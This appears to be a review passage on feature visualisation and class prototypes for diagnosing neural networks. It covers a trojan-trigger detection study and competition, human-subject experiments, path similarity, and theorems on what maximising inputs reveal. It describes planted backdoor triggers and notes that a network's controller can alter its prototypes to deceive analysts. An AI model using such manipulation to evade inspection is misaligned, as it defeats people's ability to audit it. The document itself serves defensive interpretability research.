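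The researchers also made pictures for ten internal units that contributed strongly to the target class. With the Fourier representation, these pictures did as well as prototypes of the class itself (12% for both), but with CPPN they did worse (24% against 37%). The researchers suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a combination of units, and that pictures of single units introduce irrelevant features. Prototypes of the whole class therefore seem the better choice for this kind of fault.

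Showing people everything at once raised the score only from 47% to 49%, which is within the range of chance. But different methods worked for different trojans, and the researchers could not predict which would work for which. They recommend using several methods because each has a different prior.

#### Heat maps on the same network

Before testing these methods, the researchers tried 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer. They ran each method on a photograph that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well the heat map matched the patch's position. Most of the 16 did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network at all.

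These results are not directly comparable with the percentages above, because no people took part and the task was different. But the attribution methods had a large advantage because the trigger was already in the picture. An analyst who did not know about the smiley emoji would have no reason to collect photographs with one. Selected examples would not reveal the trigger either, since the highest-scoring photographs of bullfrogs in a clean dataset would contain no emojis.

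#### How hard the test was

The test was easier than real diagnosis in some ways. The right answer was always among the eight options, while an analyst would have to think of it unaided. Casper and colleagues also note that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly.

The object triggers also had many training examples. For each object, the researchers changed the labels of about one in 1,500 photographs. In a training set of 1.2 million, that would be about 800 photographs with forks labelled "cicada", alongside roughly 1,300 photographs of actual cicadas. Many accidental faults probably arise from far fewer examples.

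In other ways the test was harder than diagnosing a classifier in practice. The participants were members of the public who could only look at ten pictures. A developer could also make more prototypes, or paste a suspected trigger into ordinary photographs to see whether the classifier's output changed.

Surveys are expensive, so the researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP ranked the methods very differently than people did. It was most confident about the right triggers when it was given the Fourier prototypes, which had been useless to people, and least confident with those from RFLA-Perturb, the best single method for people. This is a reason to be cautious about tests that use CLIP to judge how recognisable a prototype is, including the one that favoured VITAL.

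### The 2024 competition

In September 2023 the researchers opened a competition with two challenges. One was to beat the 49% record with a new method. The other was to find four more triggers, all ordinary objects, that they had planted in the same network and kept secret.

Prototype Generation came last of the four entries in the record challenge, according to MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*. Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record. They retrained an image generator to draw patches that would fool the network, and penalised patches that looked like the target class.

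The table shows the guesses for the secret triggers, as Casper and colleagues list them in their competition report. Each column gives the trigger and the wrong answer it caused.

| Entrant | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
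| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Tagade and Rumbelow identified three of the four secret triggers, even though their pictures had been the least helpful to the public in the record challenge. This may be because they interpreted the secret prototypes themselves and knew what to look for, or because the secret triggers were all objects, while the record challenge also included styles. Their one wrong answer was a Christmas tree, which is similar to the correct answer, a potted plant.

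Stronger trojans were not always easier to find. All five entrants found the spoon trojan, which worked on only 24% of photographs, but two missed the potted plant trojan, which worked on 40%.

Nguyen guessed boxing gloves for "punching bag", probably because a stronger ordinary feature hid the trigger. Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so a network could learn to associate them without any tampering.

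Generating varied prototypes, as Tagade and Rumbelow did, helps to find the trigger only if there are enough of them. If a class has 20 ordinary features that each raise the score more than the trigger does, ten prototypes could all be different and still not show the trigger.

Yun and colleagues and Nicolson, who found all four triggers, both got round this by comparing the network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a class score is to each of a long list of words, without synthesising any pictures. It ranks the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than a clean network trained on ImageNet.

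This works because the ordinary features cancel out. If boxing gloves add 5 to the "punching bag" score in both networks, and a potted plant adds 4 in the trojaned network and nothing in the clean one, the difference between the two networks is 0 for the gloves and 4 for the plant.

An analyst can use the same method to compare a trusted network before and after adapting it to a new task. But if a fault was in the data from the start, as with the weightlifter's arm in the dumbbell pictures, there may be no clean version to compare with.

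Across the original study and the competition, people identified every patch and every object with at least one method, but styles remained difficult. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be poor at showing styles, or that members of the public can't recognise a style even from a good picture. The TABOR result gives some support to the first explanation. For the style trojans, the researchers let TABOR change the whole picture instead of a small area, and 45% of people identified the jellybean style, compared with 1% with the CPPN prototypes.

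Texture matters because a medical scanner or a brand of camera can change the look of a whole image without adding any object to it. An analyst who sees nothing wrong in a prototype therefore has little reason to rule out a fault related to texture.

More recent competitions use other kinds of network. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest, run with the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in networks that forecast several measurements over time. In most earlier contests, entrants only had to detect whether a network contained a trojan or remove it.

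### Synthesised pictures against real photographs

The obvious alternative to synthesising pictures is to select the photographs that most activate a unit, which takes little more than running the dataset through the network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) included real photographs as a simple baseline in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and were surprised to find that the photographs explained the network's activations better than synthesised pictures did.

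The researchers studied channels inside InceptionV1, an image network from 2014. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. These reference pictures were either all real or all synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The participant then picked which of two new photographs activated the channel more. The researchers chose these photographs from the two extremes of activation to make the choice as easy as possible.

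The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% of the time with real ones. They were also more confident and almost four seconds faster with the real ones. Without references, they were right close to 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthesised references and 91% with real ones.

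The advantage of real photographs held for most layers and for both experts and beginners. It also held for channels the researchers had picked because their synthesised pictures looked especially clear. Participants disagreed about whether the synthesised pictures made intuitive sense, and a few found them exhausting.

However, this test may favour real photographs. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' ears. Its nine real reference images will probably all show dogs, and the right answer will be another dog. A participant can choose it without knowing whether the channel responds to the ears, the fur or the grass behind the dog. An analyst needs to know this to find a fault, and synthesised pictures should show it better, because the search can leave out anything that doesn't raise the activation.

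Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, if the channel responds to ears, covering the grass should reduce the activation less than covering an animal's head.

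The experiment involved 323 people recruited online. Different groups saw synthesised references, real ones, a mixture of both, real ones with everything blurred except the most important part, or none.

| Experiment | Synthesised | Real | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
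| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Real photographs no longer had an advantage, but neither did synthesised pictures. By the measure in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, synthesised pictures gave a gain of about 7 percentage points, as did every other kind of picture. Simple rules that ignored the references did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored about 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

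Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares were large, though, covering about a sixth of the picture. A square that hid a dog's ear would often hide its eyes too, so the test could not measure a very precise understanding.

The 2021 experiment therefore provides no evidence that people can use the theoretical advantage of computed pictures, at least for channels in the middle of a network.

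#### Larger networks and harder questions

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of test on nine networks, because InceptionV1 was old by then and the methods had been tuned for it. They tested 767 units with more than 1,900 participants. Participants again did better with real references, scoring around 80%, than with synthesised ones.

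Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand, and the synthesised pictures seemed to become less useful as the networks' accuracy went up. The pictures were more helpful for a network trained to resist small misleading changes to its input, but still less helpful than real photographs.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. They used photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, instead of those with the very highest and lowest. Scores with synthesised references fell almost to chance level, and scores with real references also fell sharply.

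People who had seen what activated a unit most could say little about photographs that activated it only a bit less. These photographs were at the 99th percentile, so they still activated the unit more than 99% of the others did. The same may be true of class prototypes, but this experiment didn't include the classes' output units.

#### Newer methods and whole classes

Two later experiments included output units, which makes them more relevant to diagnosis. Both used the task with the covered squares. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people to test MACO, a method that fixes the strength of each wave in the picture. Separate groups saw MACO's pictures with or without a mask that hides the unimportant areas, pictures made with the older Fourier method, or no pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) analyses the answers of 174 participants and reports that the type of picture significantly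 affected how often people chose correctly.

Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test of VITAL in 2025 with 42 people, who rated their confidence from 1 to 3. VITAL matches the activity that real photographs produce, so its pictures of classes are not strictly prototypes. DeepInversion, another method in the test, maximises the class score but also uses statistics of the network's activity.

| Method | Correct, classes | Confidence, classes | Correct, internal units | Confidence, internal units |
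|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 | 95% | 2.43 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MACO | 93% | 2.51 | 89% | 2.14 |
| Fourier | 90% | 2.45 | 87% | 2.05 |

These scores are far higher than the 67% of 2021, even for the Fourier method, which is essentially the one people used then, so the questions were probably easier. The test covered only four classes and nine internal units. The percentages for classes are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case MACO's 93% means three mistakes. There was also no group without pictures, so some of the correct answers may have come from common sense. For example, people could guess without pictures that covering the tiger matters more than covering the grass when the class is "tiger".

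The two experiments show that some synthesised pictures are more helpful than others. Neither included real photographs as references, so they don't show whether a good prototype of a class is more helpful than nine well-chosen photographs of it.

Synthesised pictures sometimes reveal something that real ones don't. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to features inside a diffusion model, which generates images instead of classifying them. For one feature, the dataset examples were so varied that inspection revealed no common theme, but the synthesised pictures consistently had diagonal compositions, whatever the random starting point. People tend to look for objects, so they could easily miss a diagonal in photographs of many different subjects.

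This is one striking example rather than an average, but it suggests using the two kinds of picture for different purposes. Real photographs are the better first guide to what usually activates a unit. Synthesised pictures are worth making when the photographs have nothing obvious in common, or when the suspected feature may not be in the dataset.

### Confidence and trust

None of these experiments asked people whether they would rely on the network. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) proposes one score for the quality of explanations and another for trust in a model, and reports that explanations can more than double the productivity of people who audit a system. That productivity gain doesn't measure whether people trust good networks more than bad ones.

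The closest evidence is about people's confidence in their own answers. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people were both more accurate and more confident with real photographs. In Görgün and colleagues' test, confidence also mostly rose with accuracy. The exception was that people who saw VITAL's clearer pictures of classes were more confident than those who saw DeepInversion's, but no more accurate. Both groups answered everything correctly, so a difference in accuracy could not have shown up, and this is only a hint that clearer pictures can increase confidence by themselves.

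Being confident in an answer about a network is also different from trusting the network. Someone who correctly concludes from a prototype that a network relies on a weightlifter's arm should be more confident about how the network behaves, but should trust the network less.

Another problem is that the analyst who makes a prototype already knows the name of the class. When Görgün and colleagues asked people to rate how well pictures matched a given word, they pointed out that the word reveals what the picture is meant to show. Someone who has just asked for a prototype of "dumbbell" may see a dumbbell in an ambiguous shape and stop looking. The analyst could easily show the prototype first to a colleague who doesn't know the class, and write down what the colleague sees.

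Asking more than one colleague would also help. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often participants in the 2021 experiment agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average values did not exceed 0.40, and people who saw synthesised pictures were relatively inconsistent. If two analysts draw different conclusions from the same pictures, at least one of them will trust the network too much or too little.

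To find out whether prototypes make trust more accurate, researchers would have to show people prototypes from sound and faulty networks and check whether they trusted the sound ones more. Ribeiro and colleagues did something similar with explanations of single predictions, asking people to choose between two newsgroup classifiers. The trojan study comes close for synthesised pictures, but it had no clean network for comparison, so it can't show how often people would reject a sound network because of a strange but harmless picture.

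Its results can still give a rough idea of how much a clean-looking set of pictures should reassure someone. Suppose that half of the networks on offer have a trojan, that an analyst rejects a network whenever they identify the trigger, and that sound networks always pass. With the pictures from all nine methods, people identified 81% of the object triggers. If all the trojans were of that kind, 19% of the faulty networks would pass, and the chance that a network which passed was faulty would be

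$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.19}{0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5} \approx 0.16$$

The analyst's doubt would fall from 50% to 16%, which is a good reason to trust the network more. For style triggers, people identified only 8%, so the analyst's doubt would fall only to 48%. An analyst who felt equally reassured in both cases would trust the network too much in the second, and could not tell from the pictures which case they were in.

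## What can be inferred from a network's highest-scoring input

A prototype shows how a network responds to one extreme input, but an analyst usually wants to know how it responds to ordinary ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) shows how much these responses can differ. The researchers studied TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity, and searched for the picture that most excites its output for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The resulting picture activated that output about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The researchers warn that this does not mean the network treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense. The search had found an input that excites the output more than photographs can.

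The network might also process such an input differently from the way it processes photographs. Its prototypes would then be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

### Path similarity

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check whether a synthesised image shows what a network detects in photographs. If a synthesised image of a cat does, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. A unit that responds to paws, for example, should be active for both.

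They compared pairs of pictures using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's units by activity for each picture and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five units have activities of 9, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph, and 90, 40, 10, 20 and 0 for a prototype. Only the third and fourth units swap ranks, so the correlation is 0.9, even though most of the prototype's activities are much stronger.

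Any two pictures have something in common, so the raw correlation means little by itself. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it for each layer:

$$\text{path similarity} = \frac{s - s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $s$ is the average correlation between computed pictures and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. A computed picture of a cat scores 1 if it is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is, and 0 if it is only as similar as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza.

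The researchers applied the check to InceptionV1, which they divided into 138 layers and sub-layers. They picked ten classes at random and made ten pictures for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the path similarity was close to 0, meaning the pictures resembled real images of their class no more than unrelated images did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

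One possible explanation is that the network had never seen anything like the computed pictures. To test this, the researchers recalculated the two reference values with less familiar photographs. One set came from a newer collection with the same classes, on which standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate, and the other showed objects from none of the network's classes. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar object still produced more similar activity than a computed picture and a photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though the computed pictures may be much less familiar to the network than these photographs.

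The rescaling can make small differences look large. Tagade and Rumbelow published the raw correlations for the same network and found that they lie close together until near the end of the network. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is 0.52 and $s_{\text{other}}$ is 0.50, a raw difference of 0.02 is enough to move the rescaled score from 0 to a perfect score. The position of objects in the image probably helps keep the correlations close. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions, so a cat on the left of a photograph activates different units from a cat on the right. Still, noise alone probably wouldn't keep the score near 0 across so many layers.

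A useful prototype can also get a low score. Suppose a network recognises cows entirely by the grass around them. Its prototype of "cow" might be a picture of grass, which would reveal the fault. But that picture would activate few of the units that respond to heads and legs, so it would be less similar to a photograph of a cow than two such photographs are to each other. Since the photographs also contain grass, some similarity should remain, so this doesn't easily explain scores near 0.

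### A method tuned to pass the check

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation partly in reply to this criticism. They tested it on 11 random classes, using the network's average activity on 100 real images as the standard for each class. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with that standard across all layers.

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
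| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Real images of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real images of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

By this measure, the prototypes were more typical of their classes than real images were. Rescaling the averages for ResNet-18 would give the prototypes a path similarity of about 1.4. Three pictures made with the older method had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33, below the average for images of other classes. The two teams therefore agree about that method.

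Spearman correlation does not measure the strength of the activity, so Tagade and Rumbelow also measured the absolute difference between activities. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the class average than real images were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223 layers.

However, comparing pictures with an average, rather than with one another, favours prototypes. Every photograph has its own details, such as a particular background, which partly cancel out in an average of 100. Suppose half of the variation in each photograph's activity comes from features common to the class and half from its own details. Two photographs would then have a correlation of about 0.5, and a photograph and the average of many would have one of about 0.7. A picture with only the common features would have a correlation with the average approaching 1. A good prototype should therefore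 score better than real images.

The correlation of 0.41 for images of other classes shows that much of the similarity has nothing to do with the class. A bland picture, with typical activity and few details of its own, could therefore match the average of any class fairly well. Ruling this out would require comparing each prototype with the averages of other classes too, which the published comparisons don't do.

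Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their settings by path similarity, using a single class, goldfish, which makes a good path-similarity score weaker evidence for their method. This does not seem to have distorted the results much. The settings gave a correlation of 0.564 for goldfish, not much higher than the 0.54 for the 11 test classes, and they worked equally well on InceptionV1, which was not used to choose them.

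Geirhos and colleagues call passing the check a "necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for trusting a visualisation. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass the check without revealing that the cows are irrelevant to the unit.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

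Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much anyone could learn from a perfect search. Suppose an analyst knows the highest and lowest values of a function, such as a network's probability for one class, and which inputs produce them. The analyst then uses some rule to predict the function's value for every other input.

One simple rule is to predict the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, every time. Since the function never goes above $f_{\max}$ or below $f_{\min}$, the error can never exceed half the range. This is their Proposition 1:

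$$\max_x |f(x) - D(x)| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

where $D(x)$ is the rule's prediction for the input $x$. The rule ignores the location of the two extremes, so it makes no use of the prototype.

Theorem 1 states that no other rule can guarantee anything better, even if the analyst knows that the function is a neural network. For every rule $D$ and every network $f$, there is a network $f'$ with the same highest and lowest points for which

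$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Two simple functions show why. Suppose the probability of driving depends only on $h$, the number of extra hours the train takes, which ranges from 0 to 2. Network A computes $\max(0, h-1)$ and network B computes $\min(1, h)$. A's output stays at 0 for the first hour and then rises linearly to 1, while B's rises linearly to 1 over the first hour and then stays there.

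| Extra time by train (hours) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have their lowest value at 0 hours and their highest at 2, so an analyst could get the same prototype of "car" from each. That prototype, a trip on which the train takes two hours longer, makes sense. But at one hour, A gives a probability of 0 and B gives 1. If the analyst predicts $p$ for both, the error is $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B, so at least one error is 0.5 or more.

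The difference would matter if a new line cut the train's disadvantage from two hours to one, because A would predict that every driver switches to the train and B that none does. The analyst can't even tell whether the probability at one hour is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, which is the subject of Theorem 2.

Because of the flat stretches, each network has several points tied for lowest or highest. Tilting these stretches very slightly would make the extremes unique and leave the gap at one hour almost as large.

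Some kinds of function do escape. The table summarises the results for each thing an analyst might know in advance.

| What the analyst knows about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a neural network | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | Nothing better than the midpoint |
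| It consists of straight pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It only rises or only falls | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range or more |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | Better predictions, but only if the limit is tight |
| It is linear in several inputs | Exact predictions in some cases, nothing better than the midpoint in others |
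| It is linear in one input | Exact predictions |
| It is constant | Exact predictions |

In the example of A and B, a limit on steepness would help if it were below 1 per hour, because both networks' outputs rise at that rate. A limit of 0.5 per hour would leave only one possibility, a straight line from 0 to 1. Ordinary image networks have no limit this tight, since tiny changes to the pixels can greatly change their outputs.

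Linear functions of several inputs are more surprising, because they are so simple. Suppose the probability of driving depends on how slow and how cheap the train is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One model uses only slowness and the other only cheapness. In both, a fast, cheap train gives the lowest probability and a slow, expensive one gives the highest. But for a slow, cheap train, the first model gives 1 and the second gives 0.

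A penalty on large values can solve this problem. Each prototype would then leave the attribute its model ignores at the middle of that attribute's range, so the analyst could see which attribute mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding such a penalty could make predictions reliable for linear functions. The penalty is also why the prototype in the earlier car and train example recovered the model's weights. The result doesn't hold for networks with hidden layers.

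The theorems also assume that the search finds the true extremes, and real searches can fall far short of them. The Fourier and MACO methods both try to maximise the class score, but when Görgün and colleagues gave ResNet50 the pictures these methods had made for its classes, it assigned only 21% of the Fourier pictures and 29% of the MACO pictures to the intended class.

#### Guarantees and typical cases

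A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so prototypes could still be a good guide to most networks even without one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. Networks A and B, for instance, need only one hidden unit each. But the researchers leave open how often training on real data leads to such cases.

People can learn something from synthesised pictures. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who used them to pick which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly scored well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem, which allows a person's guesses to be right about a particular unit. But for every such unit there could be another with the same visualisation for which the guesses would be wrong, and nobody knows how to tell the two apart in advance. The task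 was also easy. When later researchers used photographs with less extreme activations, people's scores with synthesised pictures fell almost to chance, as one might expect if the pictures reveal little about the middle of a unit's activation range.

If simpler functions are easier to predict, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier for people to understand. The researchers tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. For each unit, they measured how sharply the search path turned in its first steps, starting from photographs that already activated the unit strongly. Units whose paths turned less sharply were somewhat easier to understand (the correlation between turning and understanding was −0.36). A second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with understanding (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

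### Whether a test set guarantees more

Tagade and Rumbelow reply that the same objection applies to every existing way of evaluating a network. Two networks can do equally well on a test set and still give different outputs for some future input. They conclude that prototypes are a useful complement to test scores, but not a "magic bullet".

It is true that neither method can guarantee the answer to every possible input. But a test set can guarantee something about the average. Suppose the test examples are a random sample from the same source as the inputs that the network will receive in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that the accuracy on $n$ test examples is within

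$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the network's true accuracy on that source. For 10,000 examples, this is 1.4 percentage points. The result holds for any network, however complicated, provided that the developers have not used the test examples to train or select it. Prototypes are not a random sample of the inputs in use, so making more of them gives no comparable guarantee.

A test set could also distinguish network A from network B. It would only need to include some trips on which the train takes an extra hour, because the two networks give opposite answers for those trips.

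The case for using prototypes is stronger when a network's inputs will come from a new source. A horse classifier that relied on a copyright mark did well on photographs from the collection it was trained on, but a guarantee based on that test would have covered only that collection. A prototype might have included the mark and prompted someone to try photographs without it. This is a good reason to use prototypes alongside a test set, although they don't provide such a guarantee themselves.

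### When a senseless prototype counts against a network

One could accept all this and still defend using prototypes only to detect faults. A senseless prototype would reveal a faulty network, while a sensible one would leave open whether the network is sound. Alwosheel and colleagues go further, claiming that the method both builds trust in good networks and flags bad ones.

The argument that a senseless prototype is cause for alarm assumes that the network accepts it. Anyone can check this by running the prototype through the network. If the network gives it a high probability for the intended class, then the network accepts at least one senseless input, regardless of any theorem about other inputs.

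Networks that classify photographs well also give high scores to senseless fooling images, so the next premise, that a sound network would not do so, is false for images. If an analyst searches without a prior, almost every network will appear faulty. With a prior, the result depends partly on the prior, so a strange picture may come from the settings rather than the network.

The premise is more plausible for tables with a few attributes and fixed ranges, but it can fail there too. The London network predicted well, yet its walking prototypes combined a journey of 200 metres with a public transport fare of almost £9. An analyst who rejected every network with an impossible prototype would have rejected this one as well.

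The other half of the argument, that a sensible prototype leaves the rest of the network's behaviour open, is much safer. It follows from the example of A and B, and the trojan trials showed that an analyst can look at pictures of a class without noticing a fault. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that whoever controls a network can deceive analysts by changing its prototypes while keeping its ordinary behaviour the same, so a clean prototype from an untrusted supplier proves little.

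A senseless prototype can refute the claim that a network accepts only sensible inputs, but no number of sensible prototypes can prove it. Hardly any network satisfies that claim, so refuting it gives little evidence about whether the network is fit for use. How strongly a senseless prototype indicates a fault depends on how much more often faulty networks produce one than sound networks do.

The published travel prototypes allow a rough estimate for one kind of senselessness, in which another option is both quicker and cheaper than the one supposedly chosen. This was the case for 6 of the 15 prototypes from the deliberately overfitted Swiss network, and for none of the 30 from the two sensible networks. Suppose an analyst thinks a network is as likely to be faulty as sound, and checks one prototype picked at random. If it fails, the network is almost certainly faulty. If it passes, the probability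 of a fault falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.38$$

The asymmetry is therefore real for this check, but the estimate is based on a single faulty network. Checking a prototype for each of the three modes would also have caught that network every time, because all its train prototypes failed.

#### Inputs that never occur

A network that accepts a senseless prototype may still have learned nothing wrong about real inputs, provided that no input like the prototype will ever occur. The network's answers are largely accidental in any region of input space that contains no training examples. For example, a network that sorts parts on a production line, using images from a fixed camera that nobody can tamper with, could have absurd prototypes and never make a mistake.

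A senseless prototype matters more if the relation it shows also affects the network's output on ordinary inputs. In the London prototypes, for example, public transport cost more in the prototype for choosing it than in the prototype for driving. To test whether this pattern affects real forecasts, an analyst could raise the fares in real trips, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the predicted probability of taking public transport goes up. If it does, the network has a fault that matters even if no one ever makes the trip in the prototype.

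It also matters if the inputs will change. Planners often use a travel model to forecast the effects of something that does not exist yet, such as a new railway or free buses. A combination of times and fares missing from the old data may become common afterwards.

Sometimes people look for extreme inputs on purpose. A transport authority could use a program to find the fares and timetables that minimise the number of drivers a network predicts. This search would work much like activation maximisation, and it might recommend an absurd timetable because the network scores it well. Someone trying to get past an image filter might likewise search for senseless pictures that the network accepts. In these uses, such inputs may occur even if they never have before.

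### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it. In a poster, they describe exploration as generating hypotheses. This does not require a guarantee that a prototype is reliable, because a misleading one wastes only the time the analyst spends testing a wrong idea.

The two uses call for different evidence. For example, the arms in the dumbbell pictures suggest that the network relies on them. If it does, dumbbells photographed on a shelf should score lower, which can be tested. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid explanation of a network's internal workings must be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions. The claim that the network relies on the arm meets that requirement, but the observation that the prototype looks like a dumbbell does not, because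 it makes no specific prediction about photographs.

Tagade and Rumbelow's work on academic gowns and mortarboards followed the exploratory pattern. They got an idea from the prototypes and tested it on photographs, so the evidence for their conclusions comes from the photographs. Elsewhere they make a confirmatory claim, that developers can "verify that a model has learned sensible features and will therefore perform reliably". Prototypes can't guarantee that sensible features will lead to reliable performance, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the method will always give useful insights.

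Prototypes can suggest many ideas about a network, and some will seem right by chance. If an analyst tests 20 false ideas independently, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The analyst should therefore record every idea, including the failures, and test the successful ones again on new inputs.

Researchers would also need such records to find out how useful prototypes are for generating hypotheses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for ways to judge hypotheses by how well they predict a network's behaviour, and to measure a method's average and worst performance as well as its best. To test prototypes this way, researchers could pick 50 classes at random, write down a predicted mistake for each before collecting any photographs, and publish all 50 results.

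## Diagnosis compared with models built to be readable

A prototype can suggest what a network has learned, but someone still has to test that suggestion on other inputs. With an inherently interpretable model, the analyst could read what it has learned directly from the model. Whether this is a better way to judge a model depends on how much of it people can read and what its designers give up to make it readable.

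### Coefficients as trade-offs

The simplest readable model is a weighted sum, which Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, write as

$$f(x) = a_0 + \sum_i a_i x_i$$

The coefficient $a_i$ is the change in the output when the input $x_i$ rises by one and the others stay the same. In a linear discrete choice model, the utility of each option is a sum of this kind.

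Dividing one coefficient by another gives a trade-off. If the utility of a trip falls by 6 for every hour and by 0.5 for every pound, saving an hour is worth £12 to the traveller, whatever the length of the trip. In the choice model for the London trips, the coefficient is 0.994 for a driving licence and −6.11 for an hour of travel, so having a licence counts as much as cutting about ten minutes off the drive. By comparison, the prototypes left the licence's role in the network unclear.

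The same division shows how much the unexpected plus sign on interchanges matters. In the model, each extra change makes public transport more attractive by the same amount as saving seven and a half minutes. The fault was visible, but someone still had to read the model carefully to notice it.

Some neural networks compute new coefficients for every input, which lets them represent more complicated relations. Ji and colleagues warn that these coefficients may reflect spurious correlations unless the designers constrain them.

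### Networks that compare an input with stored cases

A weighted sum of pixels would be a poor way to recognise a bird, since the bird may be anywhere in the picture. Networks with learned prototypes use a neural network to compare the picture with stored cases, then take a weighted sum of the results.

In Li and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, an encoder compresses the 784 pixels into 40 numbers. The network measures the squared distance between these numbers and each of 15 learned prototypes, then uses a weighted sum of the distances to score each digit. A decoder turns the learned prototypes into pictures. Two terms in the training objective push every learned prototype to be close to a real example and every example to be close to a learned prototype. Without these terms, the decoded pictures no longer looked real.

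A reader has to look at the weights as well as the pictures of the prototypes. One learned prototype looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for the digit 2, −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7. Distance from this prototype therefore lowers an image's score for 7 more than its score for 2, which a reader could not guess from the picture.

The decoder did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, avoided the problem with ProtoPNet, which stores parts of real training photographs. To identify one of 200 bird species, it works as follows:

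1. An image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance between each cell's list $z$ and each learned prototype $p_j$. There are ten learned prototypes per species.
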